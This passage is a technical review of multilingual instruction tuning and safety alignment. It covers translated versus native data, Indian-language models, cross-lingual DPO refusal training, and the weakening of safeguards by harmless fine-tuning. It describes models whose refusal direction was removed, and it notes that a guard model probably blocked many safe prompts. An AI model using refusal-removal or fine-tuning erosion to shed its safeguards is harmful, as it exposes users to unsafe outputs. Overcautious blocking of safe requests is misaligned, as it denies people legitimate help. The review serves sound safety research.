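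*Centurio* (2025) gives a reason to use more than a small amount of multilingual data. It tuned models that take both images and text on 100 languages, varying the share of English. Languages with less data generally gained from a larger multilingual share, while those with more data gained from more English. A developer who tests only on Spanish and Chinese could therefore stop adding multilingual data too early for Odia.

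*Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026) reports only small gains in Qwen2 1.5B from mixing several languages in the tuning data. Reading-comprehension scores rose by at most 0.8 points, and fell by 0.1 in one of four settings.

It is also unclear whether a few dozen examples are enough for models that later undergo lengthy reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) notes that neither Kew and colleagues nor Shaham and colleagues tested this. A model might learn to answer in Hindi during instruction tuning and then drift back towards English.

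### Native and translated instructions

Most of the non-English data in these experiments came from machine translation. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested whether this matters, using eight base models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Their native data came from Aya, a project in which volunteers wrote instructions and responses in their own languages. For comparison, they translated an equal number of Aya's English examples with Google Translate and, separately, with Cohere's Command R model. The table averages the two translated versions:

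| Test | Source of the questions | Gemma 7B, native data | Translated data | Qwen1.5 14B, native data | Translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exams (CMMLU) | Chinese | 48.7 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| Questions about articles (TyDi QA) | Russian | 33.6 | 32.6 | 34.4 | 32.6 |
| Finding answers in a passage (XQuAD) | English | 17.4 | 14.7 | 36.5 | 27.5 |
| School maths (MGSM) | English | 32.5 | 35.2 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
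| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | English | 52.5 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 56.2 |

Models trained on native data scored higher on the two tests originally written in Chinese and Russian. On the translated maths and academic tests, native data helped Qwen but not Gemma, and the researchers found no consistent difference across models.

Translated tests can hide the benefit of native data for several reasons. A translated American exam covers the same subjects as the original, so what a model learned about China from Chinese examples helps little. Translated training data may even have an advantage because it shares the test's topics and slightly unnatural phrasing. Multiple-choice tests also don't require the model to write sentences, so stilted Chinese doesn't lower its score.

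XQuAD was also translated from English, but it requires the model to write out the answer, and native data had its largest lead on it. Fluency may not fully explain this lead. The native and translated sets contained different examples by different volunteers, and whichever set had shorter answers would have an advantage on a test that requires an exact match.

Open-ended questions gave less consistent results. On translated questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored Qwen1.5 14B at 204 out of 250 after native tuning and about 146 after translated tuning. With a different judge, native data had only a slight advantage, and only in larger models. On native questions, models tuned on native data did not score higher with either judge. So native tests are not reliably better than translated ones at revealing the difference between native and translated tuning data.

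#### Errors or missing knowledge?

Translated data can be worse than native data because translation introduces errors, or because English speakers wrote about different things. Chen, Yu and colleagues separated these causes by translating the native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back, which kept the original subject matter but introduced errors from two translations.

On the Chinese exams, this round-trip data scored higher than data translated from English in all ten comparisons, by up to 4.8 points. On the Russian test, it scored higher in six of ten. The Russian result is less reliable because Aya had only 423 Russian examples. For Chinese at least, the subject matter of the data seems to have affected scores more than translation errors did.

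This helps explain why others have found no difference. Kew and colleagues compared native conversations with translated ones and saw no significant gap, but they tested the models on prompts translated from English. Kadiyala, Pullakhandam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Capabilities with Cultural and Local Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report that a model tuned only on translated Hindi data did nearly as well as their main model. However, they made that data by translating their own set into English and back, so it kept its Indian content, and most of the main model's data also came from translation.

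Translation errors still matter when an instruction depends on exact wording. If an English example asks for three words that rhyme with "light", the words may no longer rhyme when translated literally. In *EuroAlpaca*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) tuned four models on data translated directly into European languages. The models' answers became more similar to reference answers, but their accuracy on instructions that a program can check fell by 29.8% relative to the untuned models. Sant and colleagues propose rebuilding examples like the rhyming one in the target language instead of translating them.

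For many languages, developers have to use some translation. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a mixture of native Wolof material and machine-translated instructions, with native speakers checking a sample of the translations. *UPDESH* (2025), from Microsoft and several partners, is a dataset of 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages. It supplements translation from English with examples that large open models wrote from Wikipedia articles in each language, which cover more local subjects. *UPDESH* reports significant improvements in both understanding and writing for models tuned on it.

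### What instruction tuning did for Indian-language models

Comparing a finished Indian-centric model with a general-purpose one says little about instruction tuning if the developers also changed the tokeniser or the pretraining. The main cases differ in this respect:

| Model or dataset | Starting point | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kadiyala and colleagues' models | Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4 | None |
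| Airavata | OpenHathi, a Hindi model | None |
| Updesh | Several models | None |
| Navarasa 2.0 | Gemma | None known |
| Nanda | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Tokeniser, extra layers, continued pretraining |

#### Instruction tuning alone

Kadiyala and colleagues provide the clearest before-and-after scores. They tuned two general-purpose models that already followed instructions on 485,000 Hindi and English examples, a fifth of them about Indian subjects such as law, tax and food. The table averages five tests:

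| Base model | Hindi, before → after | English, before → after | Language gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.3 → 74.8 | 87.6 → 87.9 | 16.3 → 13.1 |
| Phi-4 | 75.5 → 78.4 | 87.4 → 88.1 | 11.9 → 9.7 |

The tuning closed about a fifth of the language gap without lowering the English average. English results on harder tests were mixed. Phi-4 lost 1 to 2 points on two of them and gained on three others. Qwen's score on a difficult maths test rose from 0 to 25. Presumably the scoring program had rejected the format of Qwen's answers until tuning changed it, since the model could already do some maths.

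Some of the Hindi gain may also come from training on material similar to the tests. In trial runs on Qwen, Kadiyala and colleagues used 8% of their data, half of it in Hindi. The Hindi average rose by 3.6 points when that data included examples from the same domains as the tests, and by 1.0 point when it did not. The trial with test-related data also matched the final model, which was trained on about twelve times as many examples. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most of the benefit comes from a small amount of data.

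AI4Bharat built an earlier model, Airavata, by tuning OpenHathi on Hindi instructions. According to *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), these came from translated English datasets and two native Hindi ones, and Airavata beat OpenHathi on most tasks. The model's own paper, *Airavata* (2024), however, reports that tuning helped with tasks that test understanding but left a lot of room for improvement in writing. In Kadiyala and colleagues' later tests, Airavata did no better than guessing on four-option science questions in Hindi, and only slightly better than guessing on the easier set in English. Instruction tuning had not made up for a weak base model, although the test format could explain some of those failures.

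There is less evidence on Navarasa 2.0. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a fine-tuned version of Gemma. BHRAM-IL tested Navarasa and the later Gemma 3, but not the Gemma model Navarasa was tuned from, so it provides no before-and-after comparison. Navarasa's low scores on BHRAM-IL are consistent with light tuning adding little to a weak base, but they could also come from its trouble with the prompts.

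#### When tuning seems to add knowledge

In *IKS-Instruct*, Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on traditional Indian knowledge, including recitation methods and Vedic mathematics, in seven languages. Before tuning, the model scored near zero on measures specific to this material. Afterwards, its median score from a panel of language models was 6.39, close to the 6.54 of Nemotron-Nano, a strong general-purpose model.

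The form of the data probably explains this. The full dataset has 24,795 examples in one narrow field, with around 200 for each of the 19 mathematical methods. A method that recurs 200 times affects the loss far more than a fact that appears once, so training pushes the model to learn it. A developer could teach a model the school syllabus of one Indian state this way, but covering everything that Odia speakers might ask about would take something closer to pretraining. More data did not always help. The best model was trained on a version with 13,882 examples, and a later expansion to 20,000 did not improve on it.

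#### Nanda, where everything changed

Singh and colleagues made much deeper changes to Llama for their Nanda models. They added Hindi entries to its vocabulary, which cut the average number of tokens per Hindi word from 2.61 to 1.19. They inserted a new layer after every four existing ones and trained on the 65 billion Hindi tokens and an equal amount of English. They then tuned the models on instructions, including a set of safety examples.

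GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 80 prompts with those of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama models. The table gives Nanda's wins, ties and losses:

| Comparison | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda 10B and Llama 3 8B | 63, 7, 10 | 3, 24, 53 |
| Nanda 87B and Llama 3.1 70B | 57, 11, 12 | 2, 11, 67 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that they improved Hindi "without compromising English performance". Their English multiple-choice scores broadly support this, but the 67 losses in 80 English comparisons do not. The instruction data could explain those losses, since Meta tuned its models on far more English examples than the 39,000 in Nanda's set. If so, the models may not have lost any English knowledge.

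The Hindi results also depend on the test. On a benchmark of Indian farming, law, finance and traditional medicine, Nanda 87B scored 47.1 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 42.6. On a Hindi translation of MMLU, Nanda scored 50.1 and Llama scored 63.9. Extra Hindi training helped the smaller model, Nanda 10B, which beat Llama 3 8B on both tests. The larger model seems to have gained local knowledge but lost some general knowledge, or at least some ability to use it in the MMLU format.

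Nanda 10B's instruction data excluded translation and summarisation examples because the team had seen them harm the model's general performance. On one translation test, Nanda scored 8.8, while Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has the same base model, scored 23.1. Singh and colleagues attribute the low score to the missing examples, so continued pretraining in both languages apparently did not make up for their absence.

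### Varying pretraining and instruction tuning separately

To find out which training stage closes a gap, a developer would need to compare four versions of one base model: one with extra pretraining in the language, one tuned on native-language instructions, one with both and one with neither. Very few experiments come close to this, and none of the Indian projects above does it.

The closest experiment, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), varies the base model, the Basque text and the Basque instructions separately. Adding Basque text raised accuracy by up to 12 points and a rating based on human preferences by over 300. The gain was largest in models trained without Basque instructions, which suggests the instructions provide part of the same benefit. More Basque text did little for a base model that had already trained on Basque, and sometimes made it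 worse. The study concludes that text in the target language is "highly beneficial and possibly essential".

Two other experiments isolate the effect of continued pretraining. In an in-house test, Krutrim compared versions of Krutrim-1 with and without it, using the same instruction data, and raters preferred the version with continued pretraining. Chirkova and Nikoulina gave the same English tuning to Llama 2 7B and to Tower, a version of Llama 2 7B with continued pretraining in ten languages. Tower wrote more fluently and responded in the right language more often, but human raters did not find it more accurate. French, Portuguese and Russian were already fairly well represented in Llama 2, so extra text may have helped less than it would in Basque or Odia.

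None of these three experiments compared English and native prompts, so they provide evidence about the language gap and overall quality, but not about the prompt-language drop. The best training evidence on that drop is still the 2022 work on BLOOMZ and mT0, in which native prompts helped on some tests and pretraining stayed the same throughout.

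## Training experiments with safety data in one or many languages

Instruction tuning shows a model one good response to each request. Safety training often uses two, with a refusal as the better response to a harmful request and a helpful answer as the worse one. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Krutrim used for Krutrim-2. For a request $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

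$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each fraction measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

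Both fractions start at 1, so the loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the refusal 100 times as likely and the harmful answer a hundredth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.34.

The formula has no term for language. Training on an English pair changes parameters that the model also uses for Hindi, but the loss does not require the model to refuse the same request in Hindi.

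### Two early results that seem to conflict

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that using DPO on English data to make models write less toxic text also reduced toxicity in other languages. Shen and colleagues (2024), however, found that safety training did little to make models safer in low-resource languages, and traced the problem to pretraining.

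The two teams set their models different tasks. Li and colleagues' models had to avoid toxic text, which mainly means not producing certain kinds of words, while Shen and colleagues' models had to understand a harmful request and recognise the harm in order to refuse it. Li and colleagues also relied on an automatic toxicity scorer that covers only high- and mid-resource languages, so they could not test the languages in which Shen and colleagues found the least improvement.

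The base models probably mattered too. Li and colleagues used models with multilingual pretraining, while Shen and colleagues used Llama 2, which was pretrained mostly on English. Li and colleagues could also predict how well the English training would carry over to a language from how well the model matched English sentences with their translations in that language. A model that had seen little of a language would presumably match them poorly, so this result also fits the pretraining explanation.

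### English-only and multilingual safety data

Developers can also collect safety data in the languages where they want a model to be safe. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues worked with human annotators to collect harmful prompts in eight languages, and separated "global" harms from "local" ones. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, and varied the share of safety examples.

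*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares English and multilingual data more directly. The team started with two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction other developers had removed. These models answered most harmful requests, so almost any refusal after training would be due to the new data. The team ran DPO on different mixes of 12 European languages. The table gives the failure rate, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response. The less-resourced languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

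| Training data | Pairs | 8B, six better-resourced languages | 8B, six less-resourced | 70B, six better-resourced | 70B, six less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

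Training on English safety data alone produced most of the improvement. In the 70B model, it cut the average failure rate across all 12 languages from 68% to 5%. But the rate remained much higher in some languages, including Slovenian (19.8%) and Slovak (13.5%). Training on safety data in all 12 languages reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

The multilingual run also used 12 times as many pairs, so some of its advantage could come from the amount of data. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the run on six better-resourced languages had six times as many pairs as the English-only run and still left Slovenian at 11.1%.

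The choice of starting models may also make English training look more effective than it is. These models had already learned to refuse in several languages before their refusal direction was removed. Restoring that ability with English training might be easier than teaching it to a model that never had it.

#### Refusing in the wrong language

In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results, the 12-language mix gave the lowest failure rates only for the 70B model, although they write that it did so for both models. For the 8B model, that mix had the highest average failure rate of the four, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English-only training.

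However, English-only training made the 8B model much worse at answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal is safe, but a Slovak speaker may not understand why the model refused. The existing model GPT-OSS 20B has a similar problem. It failed on no more than 2% of the harmful requests, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence. The 70B model answered in the right language nearly every time, whatever the training data.

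The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of pairs for each. English data gave a lower failure rate than a language's own data in 7 of the 11 other languages. In Latvian, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training also transferred poorly, and the model failed on 35% of English requests. Training transferred better between closely related languages. After training on Spanish, the model failed on 1.9% of Portuguese requests.

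None of the mixes changed scores on translated academic questions by more than about a point. But fluency and correctness declined more in the less-resourced languages, particularly in the 8B model. The training data contained only harmful requests, each with a refusal as the preferred response, and the team did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

#### Better data or more data?

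The quality of multilingual preference data also matters. Developers often use a model's English answer as the standard for choosing the best and worst answers in other languages. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out that a poor English answer can then lead to poor choices in every language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment by Paul and colleagues (2025) in which 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Paul and colleagues had translated the examples from English, so good translation may be enough for general preference training.

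*LaCoMSA* (2026) also compares responses with English, favouring those whose internal representations are close to those of their English counterparts and penalising those in the wrong language. On one benchmark, this raised a Llama 3 8B model's win rate by up to 6.8 points, from about 12% to 19%. The win rate reflects general answer quality, so the gain is not evidence about refusal.

### Training for consistent behaviour

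A developer could train the model to treat translations of a request alike instead of writing refusals in every language. Lemofouet and colleagues review one such method. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines English DPO with a second loss that needs only translated requests.

For each request, they take the model's final-layer activations in ten languages, pass them through a small trained layer, and scale each resulting vector to length 1. They place the vectors side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_m$, which measure how much the vectors spread along different directions. If all the vectors lie along one line, only $s_1$ is above zero. The added loss is

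$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

averaged over requests, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes the singular values. Take two languages and $\tau = 1$. If the vectors are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If they point the same way, the singular values are 1.41 and 0 and the loss is 0.22. Training therefore pushes the model to represent the Swahili request like the English one, for which it has learned a refusal.

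The table gives the share of safe responses on one set of harmful requests:

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, before | English DPO | With consistency loss | Gemma 2 9B, before | English DPO | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
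| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 18.9% | 16.6% | 95.0% |
| Average of ten | 59.6% | 66.4% | 95.9% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 96.8% |

English DPO helped Qwen somewhat in Bengali and Urdu but barely changed its behaviour in Swahili. Adding the consistency loss raised scores in all ten languages above 90%, although the training data contained no Swahili or Kurdish responses. On MultiJail, the method also worked in five languages for which the team had used no translations, including Javanese and Thai. Qwen's average failure rate there was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after English DPO and 0.5% with the consistency loss.

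These gains are large, but the size of the original problem depends on the benchmark. Before training, Qwen gave unsafe responses to 94% of the Swahili requests in the table's test but only 31% of those in MultiJail. Much of that difference may come from how the two tests score incoherent Swahili. The main results also don't show how often the trained models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused nearly every Swahili request would score very well.

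The effect on general ability was mixed. Scores on the English academic test hardly changed, but on a multilingual version Qwen fell from 55.2 to 52.7 while Gemma rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Bu and colleagues found that applying the loss at a middle layer of Qwen preserved more of its multilingual ability but improved safety less.

An earlier method, *MPO* (2025), is meant to make a model prefer safe responses over unsafe ones as strongly in every language as in its best one. Its developers report that it improves safety more than existing methods do, with no loss of general ability. When Bu and colleagues tried it on Qwen, the share of safe responses rose from 53% to 77% in Bengali but fell from 6% to 4% in Swahili. They trained all the methods on the same data, which they acknowledge may have made some perform worse than in the original papers.

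*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) returns to translating both requests and refusals, but focuses training on internal pathways that languages share. This applies the same kind of evidence that the work on safety neurons provides.

### Learning from the model's own English behaviour

Bu and colleagues still needed English refusals. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, needed no written responses in any language. Their method, Multilingual Self-Distillation, has a model learn from its own behaviour when it can see the English version of a request. For a harmful request in Bengali, it works as follows:

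1. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the Bengali request.
2. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the Bengali request and its English translation. An instruction tells it to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
3. One of the copies writes a response. In the "on-policy" version the student writes it, and in the "off-policy" version the teacher does.
4. At each token, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, then adjusts the student to be more like the teacher.

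After training, the developer keeps only the student, which no longer needs the translation. For a response of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_t \sum_{v} P_S(v)\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for each possible token $v$ at that point. The inner sum is zero when they agree. The weight makes some tokens count more than others:

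$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\big(1 - P_S(y_t^*)\big)$$

$H_t$ measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability over its 32 most likely tokens, and $y_t^*$ is the most likely token. The weight is therefore high when the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Dividing each weight by the average weight in the response gives $\tilde{w}_t$.

Suppose the first factor is 0.9. If the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.81. If the student gives it 90%, the weight is 0.09. The word that begins a refusal can therefore count far more than a word on which the student and teacher already agree. The difference was smaller in practice. In Qwen3 8B, tokens that GPT-4o judged critical to safety had an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the rest.

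#### Results on seen and unseen languages

Qin and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. The table gives failure rates on MultiJail for two of the models, with the on-policy version of the method:

| Language | In the training data | Llama 3 8B, before | DPO | Self-distillation | Qwen3 8B, before | DPO | Self-distillation |
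|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 9.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 3.8% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 23.2% | 16.8% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 53.3% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 67.6% |
| Average of ten | – | 21.2% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 10.0% |

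The other two models also improved, to averages of 5.9% for Qwen2.5 and 2.5% for Llama 2. In Llama 3, the method worked about as well in languages missing from the training data as in Arabic and Bengali, so the model must have learned something more general than how to refuse in those two languages.

These failure rates count invalid responses as well as unsafe ones. With the off-policy version, 63.8% of Qwen3's Swahili responses failed, with 57.1% invalid and only 6.7% unsafe. Qin and colleagues found that the model reasoned safely in English and then could not write a usable answer in Swahili. Apparently, safety training can teach a model to refuse in a language it writes badly, but can't teach it to write that language well.

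General ability did not decline. Llama 3's average on multilingual academic questions stayed at 48.2, compared with 41.5 after DPO and 17.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses. Its score on multilingual school maths rose from 56.0 to 58.1.

The teacher needed both the English translation and the instruction to reason in English. With only the translation, Llama 3's failure rate rose from 2.0% to 7.0%, and its academic score fell to 30.3. Showing the teacher a correct refusal worked even worse, perhaps because the student learned a shortcut. The token weights mattered less, as the failure rate was 3.3% without them. Chinese also worked as the teacher's language for Qwen3, though slightly less well than English.

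English reasoning may not be the best choice in every kind of training. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili (2026) describes a five-week project in which safety tuning with translated reasoning beat English-only tuning, often even on English tests. The evidence is weak because the project was so small.

Self-distillation can only pass on what the teacher already does, so the student learns the wrong behaviour if the teacher answers a harmful request in English or if a translation hides the harm. The training requests were about safety, and the main results do not include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The stable academic and maths scores show that the model does not refuse everything, but it could still have become too cautious about ordinary questions on medicines or knives.

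The method also saves little money on response data. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating this data for DPO at $1,200, which most developers could afford. The method is more useful for languages in which no available model or translator can write good responses. Their ten languages included Bengali, but not the related languages Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and Odia.

### When harmless tuning weakens refusal

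A developer who adds Hindi to a model might weaken its existing refusals. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer harmful requests more often. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) observed the same effect after tuning models on maths, sentiment analysis and code, and they treat it as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

Teaching a model a new language could also weaken its safety. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who found that tuning on new or invented languages did this even when all the data was harmless.

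The largest test produced more mixed results. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples with Gemini and translated them into eight languages, including Hindi. They tuned six small models on one language at a time, then gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and in the tuning language. The table shows the share of these requests that three of the models answered before and after tuning on Hindi. The strong setting scaled the changes to the model four times as much as the gentle setting.

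| Model | English requests, before | Gentle | Strong | Hindi requests, before | Gentle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

Tuning Gemma on harmless Hindi examples more than doubled the share of harmful Hindi requests it answered. Tuning it on English examples also raised the share of harmful English requests it answered, to 44.1% with the gentle setting and 65.5% with the strong one. Qwen answered fewer harmful requests after tuning, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, which suggests that it had become worse overall rather than safer.

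Larger models changed less, but an English test could still miss a loss of safety in another language. Gemma 3 4B generally answered fewer harmful English requests after tuning in other languages, yet after tuning on Portuguese it answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Scores on a short academic test did not reliably predict these changes, so a developer can't assume that a model is still safe because its score has not dropped.

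These results may not hold for the models people use most. Hawkins and colleagues mainly tested models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, all of which already supported the tuning languages. Continued pretraining on billions of words of Hindi could do more damage, but developers normally follow it with new safety training.

One remedy is to mix old safety lessons into the new training. The most effective method that Alssum and colleagues tried stores harmful requests together with the safe model's original outputs. During the new training, it penalises the model for moving away from them:

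$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new task}} + \lambda \,\big\|f_\theta(x) - z\big\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the safe model's stored output for request $x$, $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's output, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of staying close to the old behaviour. This method kept failure rates lower than ordinary fine-tuning did while preserving performance on the new task. The team did not test it on new languages, but a developer could include stored requests in Hindi or Tamil.

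Another option is to remove risky examples before training. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) looks for examples that seem harmless but would weaken safety. It uses activations from several layers because no single layer shows all of these examples.

### Safety data written for Hindi speakers

Translated safety data may leave out harms that are specific to a place. Singh and colleagues had experts write starting prompts for Nanda, the pair of Hindi models built from Llama. The prompts covered both general dangers and situations in Hindi-speaking regions. The researchers expanded them into a dataset with eight kinds of attack and more than 100 categories of harm. The dataset's size is unclear because the paper gives both 20,000 and 200,000 examples.

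They tested the result on 1,055 risky questions in English and Hindi and on a smaller set of culturally sensitive prompts that native Hindi speakers had written by hand. The table gives the share of harmless responses:

| Model | English questions | Hindi questions | Handwritten Hindi prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda 87B | 95.8% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| Nanda 10B | 94.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 90.5% | 81.8% | 85.2% |
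| Krutrim-2 12B | 88.6% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.9% | 82.8% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.5% | 88.2% | 77.0% |

Nanda 10B and Meta's Llama 3 8B share a base model and were about equally safe on the ordinary Hindi questions, but Nanda led by 12 points on the handwritten prompts. This is consistent with local safety data helping mainly with local harms. The larger Nanda model led its Llama counterpart by 12 points on the ordinary Hindi questions and by almost 25 on the handwritten prompts.

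The comparison can't show that the safety data caused these gains, because Nanda also had a new tokeniser and far more Hindi text. Singh and colleagues did not report results for a version without the safety data. They also wrote the training data and the tests, which may share assumptions about what counts as harm. The handwritten test is also small. The paper gives its size as 212 prompts, but the percentages fit 122. If 122 is correct, Nanda 87B leads Gemma by only five prompts.

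The other two Indian-centric models in the table, Krutrim-2 and Sarvam-M, lost more of their English safety in Hindi than Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma did. Krutrim-2 scored 11 points lower on the Hindi questions than on the English ones, and Sarvam-M scored 9 points lower. Llama scored 6 points lower, and Gemma scored 2 points higher. Krutrim-2's small prompt-language drop in BHRAM-IL is therefore weak evidence of how safely it responds in Hindi. The safety scores don't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests.

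### A separate filter for Indian languages

A developer can check a model's inputs and outputs with a second model instead of retraining the first. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tuned Gemma 3 4B to label users' requests and models' responses as safe or unsafe. They used about 25,000 training examples in each of ten Indian languages and English. Most were Google translations of existing English data, while the culturally specific examples came from Hindi.

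The table gives the filter's F1 scores for users' requests, where 1 would mean no wrong labels and no missed items:

| Language | All requests | Culturally specific harms | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.951 |
| Hindi | 0.887 | 0.849 | 0.932 |
| Gujarati | 0.886 | 0.854 | 0.924 |
| Marathi | 0.886 | 0.863 | 0.928 |
| Telugu | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
| Punjabi | 0.880 | 0.851 | 0.927 |
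| Kannada | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.907 |
| Bengali | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
| Urdu | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.909 |
| Malayalam | 0.874 | 0.846 | 0.916 |
| Tamil | 0.872 | 0.844 | 0.903 |

The scores differ by only 0.02 between English and the weakest language. A small model can evidently learn to recognise harm almost equally well in all these languages when it has the same amount of safety data in each. The filter still mislabels roughly one request in eight, and it does worse on culturally specific harms than on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

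Real messages could be harder than the test requests, which came from the same collection as the training data and mostly went through the same translator. The test requests therefore contain little of the slang and mixed Hindi and English that people type.

In six languages missing from the training data, the filter's F1 ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.83 in Assamese and 0.84 in Nepali. The filter's training data did include related languages, and Gemma's pretraining probably included some text in these six. Neither the training data nor this test included Odia.

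Bramhecha and colleagues also report that the filter never blocked a safe prompt on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, but their figures don't support this. The percentages fit a count in which only one of the 450 prompts was safe and the filter blocked 263. If the team ran the whole benchmark, at least 63 of the blocked prompts must have been safe, which is about a quarter of all the safe prompts.
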